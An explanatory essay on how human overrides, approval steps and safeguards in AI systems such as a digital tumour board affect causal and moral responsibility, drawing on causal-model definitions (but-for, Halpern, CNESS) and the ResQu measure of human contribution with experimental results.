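# Human control of AI systems, the prevention of failures, and the step from causal to moral responsibility

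## What separates causing a harm from being to blame for it

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to bringing it about, whether or not they deserve blame. They are morally responsible if they are answerable for the outcome in a way that can make blame or praise fitting. Often only one of the two applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. Harm that involves an artificial intelligence (AI) system raises the same issue, but with more people and machinery between a person's action and the harm. Designers give such systems approval steps, stop buttons, overrides, alarms and automatic cut-outs, which affect both what people can prevent and what they can know.

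### The digital tumour board

*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) examines the problem using the example of a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. At an ordinary tumour board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons review a patient's data and agree on a treatment plan. The digital version is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. It scores the possible treatments and lists similar past cases. In the example, the system recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy, although the patient's health makes surgery risky. The doctor follows the recommendation and the patient suffers significant harm. The doctor might have chosen differently without the system, and may even have disagreed with it but given way because it had always been right before.

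The patient is imaginary, but the software exists as a research project. Yang, Fasching and Tresp (2017), in *Modeling Clinical Decisions with Multinomial Hierarchical Classification*, trained a version on the records of 2,869 people in Germany with metastatic breast cancer. One part of the network condenses a patient's history into a string of numbers. Another imitates the order in which a doctor decides, giving a probability first to each family of treatment (radiotherapy, surgery, or systemic therapy such as chemotherapy) and then to the details within each family, such as whether the radiotherapy aims at cure or relief. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the score. On average, a reader had to go 8.3 places down the network's ranking of 39 options to find everything the doctor had prescribed. The figure would have been 4.4 for a perfect ranking, and it was 13.9 for a list that always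 put the most common treatments first.

In these tests, a prediction counted as correct if it matched what the doctor had actually done. Yang, Fasching and colleagues (2016) state in *Predictive Clinical Decision Support System with RNN Encoding and Tensor Decoding* that their earlier prototype predicts doctors' decisions, not how patients will fare. A high score therefore shows the doctor what other doctors tended to do with similar patients. If past practice served such patients badly, the system can work as intended and still recommend the wrong treatment. Yang, Tresp and colleagues also note, in *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, that doctors often disagree over whether to prescribe antihormone therapy or chemotherapy.

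Newer systems forecast outcomes directly. *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (2026) presents a model, developed on 9,141 patients and tested on another 1,994, that estimates how much a patient would gain from chemotherapy. Using it could cut the number of patients who receive chemotherapy by 30% with the same recurrence-free rate. A doctor who overrules this model does so knowing its forecast for the patient, which is different from knowing what colleagues usually do.

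Many people contributed to the harm in Bleher and Braun's case. The treating doctor made the decision and is the operator, the person who uses or oversees the system while it runs. The developers and their company are the maker. The hospital that put the system to use is the deployer, where a head physician or medical director may have approved the purchase. Earlier doctors made the decisions that the network learned from, and earlier patients supplied the records. Bleher and Braun add a variant in which the software ran precisely and everyone used it sensibly, but the historical data contained a bias, for example against patients with a rare genetic predisposition. In this variant, the patient was harmed even though nobody in the consulting room did anything wrong.

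Real accidents have had similarly tangled causes. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the factors. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, and so failed to notice when the machine was about to deliver an overdose. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, since each failing might have caused no deaths without the others.

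### Four senses of "responsible"

Calling any of these people responsible is ambiguous. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four senses of the word, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the most general kind. Any person, machine or event that is a cause of the outcome has it, even if it is not the main cause. The treating doctor, the developers and the network itself all plausibly qualify. Formal definitions of "a cause" differ, most of all over failures to act.

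Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The doctor has a duty to care for the patient, and hospital managers are responsible for the equipment. The network's task is to score treatments, but on this account it has no duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In a common-law negligence case, the injured patient would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty.

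Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into two layers. An outcome is attributable to someone if it came from their voluntary agency, so that it makes sense to ask for their reasons. They are accountable for it, and can fairly be resented or asked to apologize, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for liability and moral attributability, but not sufficient for either. They cite an NHS England document that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because people associate it so strongly with blame. If causing a harm is only one condition among several, an investigator can trace how the surgery came about without yet accusing anyone.

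Role responsibility mostly concerns future actions, such as what a doctor should do at the next consultation, while liability and moral responsibility concern what has already happened. But after an accident, people are judged by the duties their organisation assigned them in advance. Suppose a hospital's protocol requires the doctor to check every recommendation. When one turns out wrong, it is easy to fault the doctor for breaking the protocol, even if no doctor on that ward had time for the checks. Porter and colleagues therefore set criteria for assigning duties fairly. A duty should be clear, suited to the context and compatible with the person's other duties, and the person should be able to carry it out with the abilities and support they have. Expecting someone to take over an automated vehicle instantaneously fails the last criterion because people cannot do it.

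### Cause, control and knowledge

Philosophers usually require two things besides a causal link before they call a person morally responsible for an outcome. The control condition requires that the person had the right kind of control over what they did or let happen. The epistemic condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what could follow. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, trace both conditions to Aristotle, who reserved praise and blame for voluntary acts and held that force and ignorance can make an act involuntary. They add that loss of control excuses a person only if it did not come from recklessness, and that ignorance excuses only if it did not come from negligence.

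The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates how knowledge affects blame with the case of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on the treadmill, and she falls and breaks an arm. Four kinds of awareness seem to bear on whether John is to blame: that he was starting the treadmill, that doing so was wrong or had the features that made it wrong, that someone could get hurt, and, more controversially, that he had an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse. He may lose that excuse if he overlooked a conspicuous warning sign above the button, though philosophers disagree about exactly when ignorance is a person's own fault.

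Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate conditions for moral responsibility, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some count knowledge as a part of control. This minority view has some appeal for machines, because a person who does not know what a stop button does can press it but cannot use it to stop anything on purpose.

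Habli and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision with the doctor, as an advisory system does, is not enough to satisfy both conditions. Their example is AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis. For each four-hour window, it recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The doctor can refuse a dose but cannot change how the system arrives at it, and often cannot find out. The electronic record misses some of the fluid that patients lose, so the system could recommend more when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. Habli and colleagues conclude that doctors face a dilemma, because the system adds little if they work out their own answer each time, but accepting its advice blindly weakens both their control and their knowledge. This choice is probably too stark, because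 a doctor could check only the recommendations that look odd, though noticing them still takes enough independent judgement.

The control condition has more than one reading. The most natural is that a person has control only if they could have done otherwise, but the philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects this. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, imagines steering a car to the right when he could equally have steered it left. He has what he calls guidance control because he guides the car, and regulative control because he could also have guided it somewhere else. If a hidden fault would have made the car go right whatever he tried, he would lack regulative control. He would still have guidance control, because he turned right on purpose and the fault played no part. For Fischer, guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. In later work with Mark Ravizza,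 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in its entry on moral responsibility, he analysed it as acting from a mechanism that is one's own and that responds to reasons. "Mechanism" here means the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It responds to reasons if it shows an understandable pattern of recognising good reasons to act differently and could, in some circumstances, lead the person to act on them. Hypnosis and irresistible urges don't respond to reasons in this way. A doctor who weighs the tumour board's advice and agrees with it does have guidance control, even if the hospital would secretly have blocked any other choice.

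But complaints against operators are often about something they failed to do, and in those cases it matters whether acting would have worked. Fischer discusses a case by Alison McIntyre in which a forest ranger is too lazy to light a backfire against an advancing blaze. The ranger believes that the petrol in the truck and the matches in the kitchen would be enough to light it, but the tank has leaked dry and the matches are wet. Fischer and McIntyre agree that the ranger is not morally responsible for failing to stop the fire. The ranger may well be at fault, however, for not even trying. An operator who ignores an override that happens to be broken is in much the same position.

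### Controls at the threshold

A control function is any feature that lets a human monitor, approve, correct, stop or take over a system, such as the stop button on an escalator. An automatic safeguard prevents or limits a failure without waiting for a human, such as a fuse that cuts the current to a faulty kettle. Controllability is the degree to which someone can bring a system into a desired state, or keep it out of a harmful one, in the time available. A car has the same brake pedal on ice as on dry tarmac, but it is far less controllable on ice.

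Bleher and Braun give such devices a particular place in the argument about blame. At the "threshold from causal to moral attribution of responsibility", they hold, functions for controllability and tools for avoiding failures or malfunctions become an important addition to efforts to explain what the system is doing. Their reason starts from a malfunction. Suppose the tumour board has a software error or a security flaw. Responsibility may then shift to the developers, the providers or the users, depending on what caused the fault, who knew of it and who could be expected to have control over it. Tools for monitoring and oversight help people to keep that knowledge and control, and so stop responsibility from becoming diffuse, that is, spread so loosely over many parties that its place is uncertain. (Bleher and Braun use "controllability" broadly enough to include ways for patients to manage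 consent to the use of their data.)

This is a conceptual argument, and Bleher and Braun concede that it is unclear how a digital tumour board would work in daily practice. Several of its steps need testing. For example, the argument depends on the claim that if the doctor could have cancelled the surgery and did not, that omission is among the causes of the harm. Accounts of causation differ on when omissions count as causes.

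A control must also give the operator causal power, the real ability to change what the system does or the effects it has. Porter and colleagues imagine the remote operator of a crewless ship who sees a collision coming but loses the connection before sending a command. The controls are still on the desk, but they have become a pseudo-option, which seems to give the operator influence but makes no real difference. Porter and colleagues conclude that the missing command is not morally attributable to the operator, although a failure to warn the other ship's crew might be.

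Blame also depends on epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and the action that would avert it. Bleher and Braun expect oversight tools to help with this, and a display that reveals a fault surely does, but an approval step may only assume that the person already has the knowledge. The alert planned for the 2016 prototype shows how poorly a control can fit the danger. It was meant to appear when a doctor prescribed something outside the system's top-ranked options, and to ask the doctor to reconsider or to document the reasons in more detail. In Bleher and Braun's case, the doctor follows the wrong recommendation, so the alert would not appear, although it would have interrupted a doctor who chose radiotherapy.

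Automatic safeguards can prevent a harm without giving any operator more control or knowledge, so they need separate treatment. If one fails, the question is whether the people who designed, tested and maintained it are to blame.

Even where a control works and the operator understands it, blame may not match how much the operator controlled or knew. Porter and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who bear the legal consequences of a wrong recommendation because the person nearest the harm is often the easiest to sue. An "approve" button might make a doctor think harder about the surgery, or it might only record who can be sued.

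## When failing to use a control counts as a cause

Bleher and Braun's argument requires counting the doctor's failure to cancel the surgery among the causes of the injury. This sounds odd at first, because a doctor who does nothing has no physical effect on the patient. The usual solution is to define causes by what would have happened otherwise, a definition that applies equally to omissions and actions.

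### A model with an override in it

Such definitions start from a causal model, which is a set of variables linked by equations. A variable stands for something that could have turned out differently. Facts from outside the model fix the starting values, and the equations give the rest. To find out what would have happened in other circumstances, one makes an intervention by setting a variable to a new value, ignoring the equation that normally determines it, and solving the other equations again. Engineers use the same method on machines. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) applies it to the components of a robot's controller, to find which ones led to a failure such as a gripper coming too close to a human hand. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies it to an autonomous car in simulation.

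Three variables are enough to model the tumour board. Let F be 1 if the system errs, S be 1 if the doctor overrides it, and H be 1 if the patient comes to harm. In the first version, the system books the treatment by itself and the doctor cannot intervene, so H = F and the doctor's inaction does not cause the harm. In the second version, the hospital adds an override, so H is 1 exactly when F is 1 and S is 0. If the system errs and the doctor does nothing (F = 1, S = 0), the patient comes to harm, but setting S to 1 would have prevented it. The doctor does nothing in both versions, but the inaction is a cause of the harm only when the override exists.

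### Three tests for a cause

The reasoning so far uses the but-for test from law, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The system's error also passes this test, so the error and the doctor's omission are both causes.

The but-for test fails when each of two causes is enough to produce the outcome. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses two snipers whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. If either sniper had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed the victim, so neither shot is a but-for cause, though both snipers plainly killed him.

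Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repairs the test by allowing some facts to stay frozen. A set of events is a cause if three things hold:

- The events and the outcome actually happened.
- Changing the events would have removed the outcome, perhaps while certain other variables stayed frozen at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set would have been enough.

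If no facts are frozen, the test is the same as the but-for test, so every but-for cause counts as a cause. Freezing helps when one sniper is slightly faster and the victim collapses out of the path of the slower bullet. The faster shot is not a but-for cause, because without it the slower one would have killed him. But if we freeze the fact that the slower bullet missed and remove the faster shot, the victim lives, so the faster shot is a cause. If the bullets hit simultaneously, the victim lives only if both shots are removed, so the two shots together are the cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause.

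The legal scholar Richard Wright used a different test, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the outcome but would not do so without it. Beckers (2020) translated the test into causal models in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. In the override example, the error and the doctor's inaction together guarantee the harm. The error alone does not, because the doctor might have overridden it, so the inaction is a NESS cause.

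NESS causes can also form chains, which leads the test to count too many things as causes. Suppose the faster sniper holds fire and the slower one kills the victim. Holding fire led to the first bullet not hitting, which let the second bullet hit and kill the victim. By the NESS test, the sniper who did not shoot caused the death. Beckers's counterfactual version, CNESS, adds a condition: there must be an alternative action that would not have produced the same outcome by the same chain or a shortened version of it. Shooting would have killed the victim by a shortened version of this chain, so holding fire is not a CNESS cause. The doctor's inaction is still a CNESS cause, because overriding would have prevented the harm.

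Beckers also prefers CNESS to Halpern's definition, partly because of a case about a prisoner. A loads a gun for B, but B does not fire it, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. Suppose that C fires only because B did not. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Halpern's definition therefore counts loading the gun as part of a cause of the death, even though that gun played no role in it, while CNESS does not.

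In Beckers's definition of moral responsibility, CNESS supplies the causal condition, and a separate condition covers what the agent believed. Beckers assumes that the control condition holds because a correctly running AI program controls its own actions. That assumption isn't safe for a human with an override, because people often dispute whether the override gave any control.

### Two people at the controls

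In the next example, an oncologist and a radiologist both watch the system, and S₁ and S₂ represent their overrides. The hospital can let either one stop the treatment alone, or require both to act. In another version, the radiologist copies what the oncologist does. The table shows whose inaction is a cause when the system errs and nobody overrides it.

| Arrangement | Equation for harm | But-for | Halpern (2015) | CNESS |
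|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, working override | H = F and not S | The doctor's | The doctor's | The doctor's |
| One doctor, override disconnected | H = F | Nobody's | Nobody's | Nobody's |
| Either of two can stop it | H = F and not S₁ and not S₂ | Both | Both | Both |
| Both must act | H = F and not (S₁ and S₂) | Neither | Each is part of a cause | Both |
| Both must act, radiologist copies | As above, with S₂ = S₁ | Oncologist's only | Oncologist's only | Both |

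If either doctor could have stopped the treatment, each could have saved the patient alone. Adding more overseers with the same power would add more but-for causes, but the oncologist's inaction would still be one. Whether having more overseers should lower the oncologist's degree of responsibility is a separate question that requires a graded measure.

When both doctors must press the override, each can truthfully say that pressing it would have changed nothing. Yet the system's error and either doctor's inaction together guarantee the harm, so each omission belongs to a sufficient set. Under Halpern's definition, whether an omission is a full cause or only part of one also depends on how much detail the model contains. Halpern uses the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a match would have started, and shows that adding variables for how the fire started can turn part of a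 cause into a full cause. The same happens here if the model records whether the override failed because one doctor didn't press it or because neither did.

The case of the copying radiologist has the same causal structure as an example that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once, with each shot enough to kill. On Halpern's definition, only the leader caused the death. Likewise, the harm in the hospital depends on the oncologist alone, because the radiologist would have followed if the oncologist had acted. This result is hard to accept for a two-person check, since the radiologist was there to decide independently. CNESS fits the purpose of the check better because it counts both omissions as causes.

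### A button that would not have worked

Suppose the doctor decides not to override, without knowing that a loose wire has disconnected the button. The equation is again H = F, and the inaction causes nothing. But a modeller could treat the wire as a variable, with W = 1 if it is connected. The equation is then H = F and not (S and W). This has the same form as the rule that two doctors must both act, so the equations alone do not distinguish a broken wire from a second doctor who fails to act. With the wire included, the doctor's inaction is again a cause on the NESS and CNESS tests.

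Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, builds an argument on this similarity. Two workers at a chemical plant can prevent an explosion only by pressing buttons in separate rooms at the same moment, but both keep reading magazines. In a variant, a mechanism replaces one of the workers and jams when it should press the button, while the other worker keeps reading. Sartorio holds that the two workers in the original case are responsible for the explosion, because otherwise each worker's wrongdoing would excuse the other's. In the variant, she holds that the lone worker is responsible only for not trying.

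Sartorio argues that the lone worker's inaction did not cause the explosion. If it did, a surgeon who declined to operate on an inoperable tumour would cause the patient's death. Nor can what a worker's inaction causes depend on whether a person or a machine failed in the other room. So neither worker's individual omission caused the explosion in the original case, although both workers are responsible for it. The cause was their failure to press the buttons together, and each is responsible for that failure. Sartorio therefore rejects the rule that people are responsible only for outcomes they cause, and proposes the weaker rule that they must be responsible for something that caused the outcome. In later work, Sartorio (2023) still finds it hard to ground the responsibility of such uncoordinated agents in their causal contributions.

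Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, tries to keep the stronger rule by denying that the two cases are causally alike. On this view, an omission is a cause only relative to a model, and a good model includes serious possibilities as variables. A colleague whose job is to press the button might do so up to the last second, so the model should include the colleague's choice as a variable. A jammed button will not free itself, so the model should treat the jam as fixed. The worker's inaction is then a cause in the original case but not in the variant. But if the mechanism still had a 30% chance of working up to the moment of the explosion, pressing would have improved the odds, and Whittle would count the failure to press as a cause.

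In a real hospital, a broken button can often be traced to something a person did or failed to do. Suppose a technician skipped the inspection that would have found the loose wire. The doctor can say that pressing the button would have achieved nothing, and the technician can say that the doctor was never going to press it. Both are right by the but-for test. But this case is much closer to that of the two idle workers than to that of the jammed mechanism, and on Sartorio's reasoning neither person's failure should excuse the other's. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an overseer's failure to use an available capacity from a failure in the architecture of oversight. The doctor's case does not fit neatly into either category, because the doctor intended not to use a capacity that was in fact missing.

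If the wire broke through nobody's fault, the doctor, like McIntyre's forest ranger, can be blamed for the choice but hardly for the harm. Whittle reports that most philosophers take the same view of a man who ignores a drowning child when, unknown to him, sharks would have killed him before he reached her.

A person can be responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented. Philosophers test this idea with "Frankfurt cases", named after Harry Frankfurt, in which a hidden backup would have stepped in if the person had acted differently. In the version Beckers models, Jones poisons Smith. Had he not done so, an unseen manipulator called Black would have made Jones shoot him. Smith would have died either way, but Jones's poison killed him, and the poisoning is a cause under Halpern's definition, NESS and CNESS. Jones is therefore responsible for the death as well as for the choice. He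 differs from the doctor whose button did not work because his conduct caused the outcome, even though neither of them could have prevented it.

A hidden lockout is a harder case. Suppose the button works, but software would have cancelled the override as soon as the doctor pressed it. The doctor does not press the button, so the lockout never triggers. Halpern's definition lets us hold the lockout fixed as "not triggered" while imagining that the doctor presses the button. The harm then disappears, so the inaction counts as a cause. CNESS gives the same answer, because pressing the button would have led to the harm only by a different route, through the lockout. So the doctor helped to cause the harm if the software would have cancelled the override, but not if the button was already dead, even though the doctor could not have saved the patient in either case. Whittle finds a similar instability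 in a version of the drowning case where a villain will release the sharks if anyone attempts a rescue. The answer depends on whether the model includes a variable for the release or for the villain's settled plan, and Whittle accepts that sometimes there is no fact of the matter. An investigator should hesitate to let blame for an injury depend on such a choice of variables.

### The duty to watch

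All these models include a variable for the doctor but none for the hospital cleaner, who could also have reached the button. If the cleaner had pressed it, the patient would have been unharmed, so the cleaner's inaction also passes the but-for test. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with an unwatered houseplant. In Whittle's example, Poppy promises to water some flowers but forgets, and they die. They would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but nobody counts the Queen's inaction as a cause.

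The obvious explanation is that Poppy had a duty and the Queen did not. This is a problem for reasoning that first establishes what caused a harm and then uses that finding to assign blame. If "the doctor's inaction caused the harm" already means in part that the doctor was supposed to prevent it, then the causal finding is no longer neutral.

One response is to build norms into the theory explicitly. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that equations are not enough and adds a theory of what normally happens. Whittle lets norms select the variables but holds that the facts about what depends on what are objective. Once the override is in the model, no duty changes what pressing it would have done. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that two influential norm-based approaches both fail in cases of double prevention, where one thing stops another that would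 have stopped the outcome. Cutting the wire to a stop button is one such case, so the dispute applies directly to controls.

Another response is to accept that the cleaner's inaction was a cause and explain the difference in blame by duty and knowledge. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, asks for a fuller explanation of why the law should treat omissions as causes when it could treat them as a separate ground of responsibility for results. For investigating accidents, it seems clearer to establish first whose action would have prevented the harm, and then ask which of those people had a duty to act.

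Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, partly achieve this with an auditing system for teams of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. It reports separately whether someone breached a duty and whether the breach made a difference. If a supervisor failed to send a stop command that would have arrived too late, the system classifies the supervisor as negligent but not as a cause. But the causal analysis also depends on duty, because it includes a variable for an unsent command only if somebody was required to send it.

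The simulated accidents include 74 in which a machine starts up and strikes a maintenance worker because nobody issued the required halt. Audita traced every one to the missing halt. Language models acting as judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs, unless the researchers included the party that should have issued the halt in the list of candidates. The judges were older open models, and Audita's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the correct answers came from the same theory of causation that Audita applies. The judges' errors still show how easily someone looking for the culprit can overlook a party that failed to act.

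Du and Chen also ran a team of language models on school-level maths problems, and one model had a declared duty to combine the others' answers correctly. In 138 of the 145 failures they analysed, this model and the one that made the original error were joint causes. They explain that an agent with such a duty is a but-for cause of nearly every bad outcome that fulfilling the duty would have prevented. When they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

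Whoever assigns the duty to monitor therefore has much influence over later findings of cause and fault. A hospital can name the oncologist as monitor with one line in a protocol, and this makes the oncologist's inaction a candidate cause of every harm that monitoring could have averted. The system's error is still a but-for cause in every version of the example, and the legal scholar Andrew Simester, whose account Stark examines, holds that one person's failure to intervene cannot relieve another of causal responsibility. The assignment can also be a cause. If the oncologist had forty other patients that morning and would have caught the error with more time, the staffing decision also passes the but-for test, and the people who made it belong in the causal model.

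## Measuring how much the human contributed to the outcome

Tests such as but-for and CNESS can show that a doctor's inaction was a cause of the harm, but not how large a part it played. A graded measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern counts how many other things would have to change before the person's action made the difference. If that number is N, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When either of two doctors could have stopped the treatment, each has a degree of 1, and adding more overseers with the same power would not lower it. When both had to press the override, each has a degree of 1/2, because the other would have had to press it too. (Beckers also grades responsibility, but by what the agent believed.)

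In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) object that this measure suits only a single event in which everyone's actions are known. A designer needs to know beforehand how much an operator will contribute on average, over many uncertain cases. Their model expresses this average contribution as a percentage.

### From information to a percentage

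The model divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Either the human or the AI can carry out any stage, and each can use the other's results. At the digital tumour board, the network reads the patient's record, scores the treatments and recommends one. The doctor examines the patient, forms a view and chooses a treatment. The implemented action, Z, is the treatment the patient receives.

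To separate their contributions, Douer and Meyer use entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before one sees it. (H now stands for entropy, not harm.) If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X once one knows Y. The human share is

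Resp(Z) = H(Z | the automation's variables) / H(Z).

The machine's variables are everything it acquired, concluded and selected. The human share is 0 if these variables predict the action perfectly and 1 if they don't help predict it. The model has no noise inside the system, so whatever the machine's variables leave unexplained counts as the human's contribution.

Often a human sees a machine's classification, Y, before making the final choice, X. The action is then whatever the human chose, so the formula reduces to H(X|Y)/H(X).

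Suppose a machine flags 30% of scans as suspicious, and a doctor departs from its answer at random in 5% of cases. The doctor then treats 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32% of scans as suspicious, which gives H(X) = 0.904 bits. Once the machine's answer is known, the only uncertainty is whether the doctor departs from it, so H(X|Y) = 0.286 bits. The doctor's share is 0.286/0.904, or about 32% (the match with the earlier 32% is a coincidence). If the doctor departs in only 1% of cases, the share is about 9%. The share is much larger than the rate of disagreement because rare, unpredictable events add a lot of entropy relative to how often they occur.

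This example also exposes a weakness of the reduced formula, which includes the machine's answers and the human's choices but not which patients were ill. A doctor who picked the 5% by rolling a twenty-sided die would get the same score as a colleague who overruled the machine equally often because it was wrong. A doctor who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. One who reversed every answer would score 0, since the machine's answer would still predict the doctor's. A doctor who examined every scan carefully and always agreed with the machine would also score 0.

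*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether doctors use information that patients' records lack. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are nearly the same and repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs at random. If the real decisions fit the outcomes clearly better than the shuffled ones, the doctors were using such information. Emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding passed this test, although a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than they were.

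In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do by seeing the human's decisions as well as the AI's predictions. Random decisions would add nothing on this measure. Radiologists' reports on chest X-rays added some information to the predictions of each of five AI models. In a deepfake video detection task, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value and unaided people's judgements about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions carried only about 30%, so these people had discarded much of the information in those predictions. The ResQu formula would count their departures from the AI's predictions as human contribution.

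### What the model predicts for a rational operator

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each as a target or not. A human operator sees the classification, has some independent information, and makes the final decision. The system and the operator each have a detection sensitivity, which measures how well they can tell targets from other objects. It is the distance between the average readings for targets and for other objects, in standard deviations. The readings overlap heavily at a sensitivity of 0.6 and only slightly at 3.

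This operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and gives its answer the appropriate weight. The human share then depends mainly on the ratio of the human's sensitivity to the machine's. The share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to 0 when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. If the human is three times as sensitive as the machine, the share is nearly 100%. When the two are equally sensitive, it is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator can see.

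These figures apply when the human and the machine's designers weigh mistakes in the same way. If the designers care far more about missed targets than the operator does, the machine will raise many alarms that the operator has reason to reject. Even when the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, a large difference in their decision thresholds raises the human share from under 10% to 40–50%.

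The operator in this system can overrule the machine every time, so by the but-for test the operator's decision to fire is a cause of every wrongful strike. Yet the operator's share in the outcome may be close to 0, because a rational person would nearly always have followed the machine. The two results are compatible because the but-for test applies to a single strike, while the share describes how the operator's decisions vary over many strikes.

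The model also gives the same score to two designs that are considered very different in policy debates. In an approval-first design ("human in the loop"), the weapon fires only if the operator authorises it. In a veto design ("human on the loop"), it fires unless the operator stops it. Information flows the same way in both, so a rational operator makes the same decisions and has the same share in the outcome. But this result depends on the model leaving out time. If the operator is distracted or too slow, the weapon fires in the veto design but not in the approval-first design.

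Besides simplifying time, the calculation assumes that the human and the machine observe unrelated features of the object, that their abilities stay fixed, and that their behaviour follows a stable statistical pattern that long observation would reveal. Learning, fatigue and software updates break that pattern. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the human's share at different times to see whether it stabilises.

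### How people behaved in the laboratory

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. The students played factory quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether the item it represented was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed the machine's classification. Students lost two points for missing a defect, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and earned one for a correct answer.

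The researchers set the students' sensitivity by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Half the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3. Every student worked with a poor machine (sensitivity 1), which was right about 69% of the time, and a good one (2.3), which was right about 87% of the time. They did 100 trials with each machine, the first 50 mainly for practice. Afterwards they answered questions about how much they had contributed and how much they had relied on the machine.

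| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

As predicted, the students contributed less when the machine was better and more when they were better. The prediction was furthest off for the weaker students with the good machine, whose share was 46% instead of the predicted 12% because they overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often. Their combined sensitivity with the machine was 2.0, below the 2.3 they would have reached by copying its answers. The weakness of the formula in practice is that extra "contribution" like theirs can make inspections worse.

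A second experiment with 30 other students, all with a sensitivity of 1, produced almost the same gap (43% measured, 12% predicted). These students also used a machine that was equally sensitive but so cautious that it flagged 65% of intact items. The model predicted that they would rely on this machine much less, raising their share to 73%, and the measured share was 85%. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, so the model ranks situations well, but its predictions can still be off by more than 30 percentage points.

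The students' sense of their own contribution correlated closely with the measured share (0.94). That sense depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had actually contributed. They also rated the statement that a human using the system remains responsible for the classification. Even the weaker students with the good machine gave it 4.3 out of 7 on average, so they did not seem to think that a small contribution removed responsibility.

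The students did a simple task with immediate feedback, and people may judge their own contribution less accurately in open-ended work. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who had shaped the goals in 638 real collaborations with language models. The models' share was 11–26% overall, but substantially higher for the detailed requirements. When participants in a user study saw such an analysis, their ratings of their own contribution shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale.

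### Judging a single past event

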